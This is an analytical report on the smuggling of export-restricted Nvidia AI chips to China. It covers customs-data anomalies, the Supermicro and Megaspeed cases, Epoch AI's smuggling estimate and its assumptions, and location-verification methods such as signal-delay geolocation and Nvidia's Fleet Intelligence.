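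This two-way trade makes it harder to detect transshipment by looking for the same goods leaving Malaysia again. A server sent on to China should appear first as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and then as a Malaysian export to China or Hong Kong. But Malaysian factories also export their own electronics, and a smuggler can declare the server as something else. Trade from China to Malaysia is large too. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, lists Malaysia among the main destinations for China's exports of chips and computer hardware.

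The most likely explanation for the 2025 surge is that data centres in Malaysia bought most of the equipment, some of it early to beat the May deadline and some for Chinese customers. The unusual growth was a good reason to investigate, but it did not show how much of the equipment left the country.

### Why Singapore looks so large in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts raised similar suspicions about Singapore. According to Fortune, about 18% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers billed in Singapore, but Nvidia and Singapore's government both said that shipments to the country accounted for only 1–2%. On quarterly revenue of $43 billion, those shares would mean that Nvidia billed nearly $8 billion to Singapore and delivered less than $1 billion worth of goods there.

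The difference arises because a multinational's central purchasing office in Singapore can receive the invoice for servers that a factory in Taiwan ships straight to a data centre in, say, the United States. TrendForce notes that Nvidia reported revenue by billing location and had no obligation to disclose where the chips physically went. Customs data are better evidence of where the chips went because they record shipments. An analyst who added the full 18% to Singapore's stock of chips would greatly overestimate that stock, and assuming that the missing goods had gone to China would greatly overestimate smuggling.

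Diversion could still account for part of the money. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who the final users would be, in transactions worth around $390 million. That is about 5% of the $8 billion in the example above, so a case this size could easily go unnoticed among ordinary invoices.

Goods that do enter Singapore can also be disguised there. A commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) argues that the authorities regulate entry and exit relatively well but have limited knowledge of what happens inside warehouses, where someone can relabel a server and send it elsewhere. The export record would then be false even though the import record was accurate. The United States has asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there, but this would help only if the monitoring continued after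 the chips cleared customs.

### The 50 shipments found by C4ADS

In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, also reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. Other parts of its investigation covered purchases by Chinese universities and the ownership of Megaspeed.

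C4ADS worked from Southeast Asian trade data and company records, and counted only chips named in them. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* lists the models as the A100, the H100 or GH100, and the AD102 series. The AD102 is weaker evidence of an AI build-up, since Nvidia also uses it in gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam and then to Hong Kong. Vietnam has testing plants, so there could be an innocent reason for sending chips there.

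In earlier work for the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company also exported similar hardware. An import alone would be consistent with a Vietnamese data centre, but when a company buys restricted hardware and soon exports something very similar, investigators have reason to ask whether it ever meant to use the equipment.

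Profit New Limited and ELB International dominated the imports into Hong Kong. All Eyes on Wagner had identified ELB a year earlier, although it and C4ADS may have found the company in the same trade data. Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on one day in March 2025, equal to 65% of the value of all 50 shipments. Much of the value in the "consistent pattern" that C4ADS describes therefore comes from that day. Tom's Hardware suggests that Profit New was preparing for tighter export controls in April. That is doubtful for A100s and H100s, because the United States had restricted both since 2022 and the April change concerned Nvidia's H20.

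Some high-value entries had no figure for weight, freight or insurance, and some had suspiciously round values. These could be signs of false paperwork, but they could also result from hurried form-filling or gaps in the copy of the records that a data firm sells. An analyst would need to know how often the same faults occur in records of ordinary electronics shipments, and the published accounts don't include that comparison.

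The C4ADS total of $13.4 million is tiny compared with other evidence. It would buy roughly 450 chips at about $30,000 each, the average price in the university purchases that C4ADS found. The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 is 290,000 H100e. Hao Global's purchase of 60 baseboards alone was worth four-fifths of the C4ADS total. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that in 2024 a trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of one shipment from Hong Kong to mainland China worth $103 million, nearly eight times the C4ADS total.

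C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. One reason is geography. The Hao Global baseboards travelled from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong, so they would not appear in Vietnamese, Indian or Malaysian records. Shipment descriptions can also be false or incomplete. Hao Global's owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million in actual or attempted exports, and Newsio (2025) reports that his operation allegedly falsified shipping papers to misclassify the GPUs. A search for "H100" misses shipments that exporters deliberately mislabelled, as well as those honestly declared as a "server" without listing the chips inside.

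An analyst also cannot correct the total by multiplying it, because nobody knows what proportion of diverted shipments have records that name the chips. If the proportion were one in ten, $13.4 million would imply $134 million through the routes covered, and if it were one in a thousand, $13.4 billion. The proportion probably also changes as smugglers learn what investigators search for. The 50 shipments are more useful as leads, because an agency with legal powers can use the sender, recipient and date to request the invoices.

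## How have diverted chips been discovered, and how many were missed?

The largest known cases were discovered when auditors, government agents or journalists asked whether a buyer could be using all the chips it ordered. By then, many of the chips had allegedly gone to China. US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations by mid-November 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026). Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but the two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, remain largely unproven. Estimates of how much smuggling went unnoticed depend heavily on those two cases.

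### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, ordered servers as though for its own use, received them via Taiwan, and had a logistics company send them on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false documents to get the orders past Supermicro's checks.

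The earliest known suspicions came from Supermicro's compliance staff. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, says the staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a friendly auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

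An audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. The Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases that December, and prosecutors say the defendants used replicas again. This time surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months later.

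According to the indictment, Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought 80,000 chips, so $510 million would have bought about 16,000 at the same average price. But prosecutors also say in the indictment that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

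Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026 and says he must testify if prosecutors ask him. His plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or whether Liaw took part. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the people involved deceived it.

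### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, appears to be a different company from Company-1. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after activity that the Department of Justice calls suspicious but does not describe. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 over possible false declarations connected with server purchases. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list the same month.

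None of this was public when the New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly re-exported some to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relayed the report along with Nvidia's denial that Megaspeed had ties to China.

Bloomberg then compared what Megaspeed had bought with what it had installed. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's account of the investigation. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI puts the difference at about $1.7 billion and 111,000 H100 equivalents.

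Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. More than half the imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, its newest at the time, so many of them must have arrived late in the period. If Nvidia made its catalogue even a few months before November, the catalogue would have missed recent deliveries, along with any chips in storage. Megaspeed might also have had equipment at a site that Nvidia didn't include. Epoch AI says that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 could have gone to China.

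Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, Tom's Hardware reports. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to review its stock of GPUs. If the firm matched serial numbers to import records, its review could show more reliably than either company's assurances whether GPUs were diverted.

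Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the "no sell" listing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The New York Times put the figure at more than $800 million for October 2025 to February 2026, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports. Both figures probably describe largely the same shipments, to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary. The shipments would contain about 16,000 chips at $50,000 each.

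If Nvidia blocked only direct sales, Megaspeed could still have bought from distributors and server makers. Nvidia hasn't explained these shipments to the New York Times, although its general counsel says the block remains in place. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed. If so, some of the deliveries may have been lawful.

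Malaysia is now investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. The company didn't need a permit to import them, but since July 2025 Malaysia has required one to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Investigators can therefore compare import records with export permits and with the servers still in the country.

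On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several related companies on its trade blacklist because it considered them a significant diversion risk, which is a lower standard than proof in court. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the November statement announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive.

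Chinese companies may also have used chips that stayed in Malaysia. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia hardware for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. YTL calls the allegation speculative. Such rentals were generally lawful at the time. They would not account for any of the 50,000 missing chips, because the rented chips would still be in the data centre.

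### Smaller cases

Singapore's fraud case over $390 million of servers became public in early 2025. Dell and Supermicro had made the servers, and a preliminary investigation suggested that they might contain Nvidia chips subject to US controls. Fortune (2025) reports that the servers went to Malaysia, but Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country didn't know whether they had stayed there. He asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Prosecutors might be able to prove the alleged fraud without finding out where the servers ended up.

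In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China. At eight GPUs per server, that would be about 600 chips. In California, federal authorities arrested the owner of a technology company, accusing him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

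The Florida case, which involved 400 A100s, had a more obvious warning sign. Prosecutors say the buyer, Janford Realtor, was a property company that had never completed a property deal. It had no apparent use for the chips, and a seller could have discovered this with a basic check on its customer.

Authorities have also stopped some shipments in transit. Fortune describes two disrupted smuggling attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. Malaysian customs intercepted at least five illicit shipments of high-end chips in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. The known quantities from these interceptions are far smaller than those in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

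### Purchase records inside China

Investigators can also find diverted chips by looking at buyers' purchases. C4ADS searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, and found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The buyers got the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies that C4ADS calls "uncredentialed". Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry.

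These records can identify a final user, which customs records often can't. They are weaker evidence of how or when a chip entered China, because a supplier could have lawfully imported an older model before the United States restricted it and sold it years later. The figure of 56 is a minimum, since C4ADS again counted only chips that the documents named.

Bloomberg used Chinese tax invoices to show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, had obtained about 300 servers and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. At eight GPUs per server, these would hold about 2,400 chips, more than forty times the number that C4ADS found. The invoices didn't show who originally supplied the servers or which chips they contained, but every possible configuration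 would have been subject to US controls at the time.

Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* mentions Chinese proposals to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen desert data centres. The proposals suggest that demand was high, but they are weaker evidence of diversion than purchases are, because a company can apply to build a data centre before it has found any chips.

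### The delay before charges

Prosecutors indicted the Supermicro defendants ten months after the $510 million of shipments and almost two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began, around October 2023. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice (2025) filed a criminal complaint in Houston alleging a conspiracy going back to November 2023. Megaspeed was blacklisted about two years after the Commerce Department began its investigation.

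Some delay is unavoidable, because investigators have to gather invoices and messages from several countries and may not want to alert the suspects. Accounts differ on whether outside pressure added to the delay in the Megaspeed case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed Commerce agents about the case in August 2025. Some officials feared the contact could taint the investigation, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. In a joint statement, the two departments said only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. Speedmatrix's imports continued for months after the handover.

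Delays also distort any count of known smuggling, because the most recent cases are the least likely to be public. Epoch AI published its list of alleged diversions in April 2026, a month after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment. The list totals about 282,000 H100e, of which the Supermicro case accounts for 141,000. A list published in February would have totalled about half as much, even though all the chips had already moved.

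### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). This excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips leaving the legal supply chain and another from chips reaching users in China, then combined the two.

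The first route, diversion, starts with the list of alleged cases, which total 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that. Epoch AI marks only one entry as supported by a plea deal, Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, which make up less than 1% of the total. Epoch AI reduces the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures because some of the chips may not have reached China. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, and its central assumption is that 80% of what was alleged is true. Taking the middle of its ranges for the two large cases and applying that discount to the whole list leaves about 150,000 H100e.

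Epoch AI must then allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. It does this by dividing the known quantity by a detection rate, the proportion of all diverted computing capacity that has become public. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80% for this rate, with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%. Epoch AI doesn't explain the discrepancy. This is how the rate changes the total if the known quantity is 150,000 H100e:

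| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Missed (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 | 37,500 |

Moving from 80% to 60% changes the total by 62,500 H100e, while moving from 25% to 10% changes it by 900,000, so uncertainty at the low end of the range affects the total much more.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on studies of other crimes, which found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trade because one exposed smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is plausible for a repeat offender such as the alleged Supermicro network, but less so for someone who makes one shipment and stops. The claim that authorities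 and journalists missed three-quarters of the smuggled chips is therefore mostly an assumption in the model.

The second route, resale, starts with the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, based on the Wall Street Journal and New York Times investigations. Its range for each seller's volume is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total in this example to about 146,000. Its actual estimate for 2024 is 169,000.

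Epoch AI allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times found that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. One distributor, Gate of the Era, had sold $400 million worth. PC Gamer, summarising the investigation, says that sellers charged about $489,000, a premium of around 50%, for a rack of B200s the size of a large suitcase.

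Counting sellers can make the estimate too high, because a broker might advertise chips that he only hopes to find later, and chips that pass through two brokers could be counted in both their sales. It can also miss companies that arrange their own imports, which are harder for journalists to see, so Epoch AI adds an allowance for them.

Epoch AI combines these uncertain numbers using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its assumed range and calculates the total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is, if the assumed ranges are reasonable.

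| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI gets the combined result by averaging draws from the two routes, with more weight on the diversion route. The combined lower bound is higher than that of either route because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. This narrowing assumes that the routes' errors are independent, but some cases appear in both, and an error in one of those cases would shift both estimates in the same direction. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

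Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. That is stronger than its model supports, because the combined interval leaves at least a 5% chance of a lower total and the diversion interval goes down to 180,000. If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips and only a little over half of the Supermicro servers had reached China, known smuggling would be about 100,000 H100e. The total would then exceed 300,000 only if less than one-third of smuggling had been detected.

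Epoch AI estimates China's legal imports and domestic production at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the country's computing capacity at the lower bound of the smuggling estimate, a third at the median, and more than half at the upper bound. Smuggling could therefore be a secondary problem or China's main source of AI chips, depending on the unknown detection rate.

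### Comparison with other estimates

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. He arrived at 452,000 H100e for the two years together, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI compares the medians by year:

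| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Over both years, Epoch AI's median is 23% higher than the others' in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. For 2024, it puts the share of smuggled chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at about 83%, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwell chips, partly because the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times investigation both mention large quantities of them.

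The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the three estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale route uses CNAS's method and most of its ranges for sellers and sales volumes. If CNAS overestimated how many chips a typical seller handles, ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's resale figure would both be too high. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also gave Epoch AI feedback on its report. Epoch AI's diversion route is the most independent part because it uses indictments and reports on individual cases, but it relies on the assumed detection rate. The intervals are also so wide that they would overlap even if one median were several times another.

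Serial numbers could provide a better check. Suppose investigators recorded the numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips on sale in China, and manufacturers' records showed that 250 of them came from known cases. The detection rate would be about 25% if the sample was typical of the whole market. Researchers can't do this yet with public evidence. Supermicro's servers were popular with the black-market sellers in the Financial Times investigation, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how many had come through the alleged Supermicro scheme.

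## Can chips be checked after they have been sold?

In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the alleged diversion happened after the seller had approved the buyer and shipped the servers. Detecting this kind of diversion requires checking chips that the seller no longer owns. The least intrusive method is to ask the owner to sign a statement, and the most intrusive is to have the chip report its location. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some foreign customers to accept location reporting, and Congress may soon mandate some form of checking for all advanced AI chips sent abroad.

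### Signed declarations

Nvidia already makes buyers of its high-end servers certify where and how they will use them, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. The licences available since January 2026 for selling chips such as the H200 to China go further by requiring licensees to document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

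A declaration costs very little and needs only the buyer's cooperation. It records what the buyer promised, which is mostly useful in court, as in Singapore's fraud case.

Sellers can also compare a declaration with public records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends checking whether the declared use fits the customer's line of business, and searching company filings for hidden owners. The first check should have stopped the Florida property company from buying A100s. But a genuine cloud company would pass both checks and could still resell its servers a year later.

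### Visits

An inspector on site can count the machines and read their serial numbers, but the owner has to let them in, and American officials abroad usually need the host government's agreement too. Avellar considers visits effective but too labour-intensive to be routine, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. A video walkthrough directed by an auditor is cheaper but easier to stage, and an owner could even generate the footage with AI. Visits can also be staged, as prosecutors allege happened with the replica servers in the Supermicro case.

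The reliability of a check depends heavily on who the inspector works for. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro often do the checks, and they have an incentive to sell. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Independent auditors accredited by BIS would have less reason to ignore violations, but BIS has no accreditation system. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia now says it will check customers' sites after delivery. That should mean more visits, but the inspectors will still report to the seller.

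According to Avellar, BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that this would still leave it short of resources. Any plan that relies on government inspectors visiting most foreign data centres is therefore unrealistic for now.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China. Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge. BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* adds that five people in the server supply chain said the authorities had tracked products from Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD. The sources are anonymous,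 but the report is easy to believe because trackers have been used in export cases for decades.

A tracker works without the buyer's cooperation, so it can be used against someone who would fake an inspection. It can show the route a shipment took and the warehouse where it stopped, even when the customs papers are false. But it follows a box or a server rather than the chips inside. If it stops transmitting, a smuggler may have found it, or its battery may have died. BetaNews reports that buyers in China already search shipments for trackers and remove them.

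The device is probably the cheapest part of this method. Agents still have to choose the shipment, get access to it and follow up the signal, so the method is better for investigating existing suspects than for monitoring the whole market.

### A registry, and how many chips to inspect

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place or country where it is supposed to be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, compares location checks to the system for stolen mobile phones, which lets networks refuse to connect handsets whose numbers are on a blocklist. The comparison is limited because an AI chip can run without contacting anyone outside the building, whereas a phone is of little use without a network.

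No industry-wide registry of AI chips exists, though Nvidia has partial records, such as its catalogue of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. A full registry would require manufacturers to enter every chip and each later owner to report moves, resales and scrapped equipment. Printed serial numbers are also a weak way to identify chips. In the Supermicro case, the smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, GZERO Media reports.

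With a reliable list, inspectors could check a large stock of chips by examining a small sample. They would choose serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a proportion p of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes none of the missing ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip, inspectors need to choose n large enough to bring (1 − p)ⁿ below 5%.

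| Proportion of chips missing | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 37% (the alleged gap at Megaspeed) | 7 |

These numbers hold for any stock much larger than the sample, so checking 299 chips is enough whether the owner has 20,000 or 200,000. Even if someone removed only 500 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 299 would have about a 78% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

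The sample has to be drawn from the list of delivered chips, because inspectors who choose from the racks in front of them cannot pick a missing chip. It also has to be spread across many racks. Checking whole racks would be quicker, but 299 chips fill only about four racks of 72, and if 1% of the racks were missing, four chosen at random from the list would reveal it only 4% of the time. An owner with several sites could move chips between visits unless the inspectors visited every site at once.

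A missing chip doesn't prove diversion, because chips break and are sent for repair. If 1% of an honest owner's chips were out for repair, a sample of 299 would include about three missing chips. The inspectors would need repair records, and probably a larger count, before accusing anyone.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Software could make these checks far more often than people can. IAPS prefers to locate a chip by timing messages between it and "landmark" servers in known places, because nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal and that satellite reception is unreliable indoors.

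In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. This is only a maximum distance, because cables bend and routers add delays. A chip in the next building could also take 10 milliseconds to reply.

A rough location is often enough to enforce an export rule. If a chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds even over a straight cable. The check can't distinguish Johor from parts of Indonesia, but it can rule out China with plenty of room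 for error.

It is much harder to tell from signal delay whether a chip is in Taiwan or mainland China. The strait between them is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, which adds only 1.3 milliseconds to a round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily be larger than that.

A later, unsigned paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to narrow down a chip's location. Several landmarks measure how long the chip takes to reply, typically sending 20 messages in a row and keeping the shortest time because it includes the least congestion. Each landmark's shortest time gives a circle around it, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. The paper cites experiments that were accurate to about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and similarly precise in the United States using 450. IAPS gives a wider range of 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method.

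Part of that precision comes from calibration. The landmarks first measure how long messages take to travel between them, to learn how far a signal usually gets in a given time on ordinary networks, which is less than the physical maximum. They then use a limit that covers about 95% of the measurements, so some chips inside their permitted area will appear to be outside it. The unsigned paper therefore recommends repeating the test over hours or days before flagging a chip.

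A smuggler could also exploit the calibration. If ordinary traffic covered only 100 km per millisecond, a calibrated system would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip was at most 500 km from the landmark. A smuggler with dark fibre, a private line with no other traffic, could get the same time from nearly 1,000 km away. This would be expensive, and it still wouldn't let a chip in China pass as one in Johor. Adding delay or routing the signal through another country doesn't help the smuggler, since it can only make the chip look farther away.

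The more serious attack is to impersonate the chip. A chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that if someone extracted the key, a different machine in the permitted country could answer in the chip's place. Most AI chips also can't run the timing exchange themselves and need an ordinary processor beside them to relay the messages. That processor must not hold a copy of the key, or it could stay in Malaysia and keep answering after the AI chip was moved to China.

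The method needs the chip designer to supply the keys and software, and the owner to let the messages through the firewall. IAPS estimates that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Grunewald told Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that the method relies on an identity feature modern GPUs already have, and researchers have demonstrated it with H100s.

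A chip can reply to these checks only when it is switched on and connected, so they give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. They also can't detect remote rental, because the rented chip is where it should be.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Since December 2025, Nvidia has had software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can report a chip's location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented it as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified in Congress, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use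 Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free.

The owner installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the program works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore provides weaker evidence for H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips and make up a large part of the equipment already abroad.

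Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses communication delays along with other server data, which would make it a version of the landmark method, but it is a brief report from a minor outlet. Nvidia hasn't set a date for compliance, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties. Penalties matter because the owner controls the servers and could remove the program.

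Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If these were all Blackwells, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, or 8% of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The early customers installed it voluntarily, so they are very unlikely to include a company planning to divert its chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that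 the last senator whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

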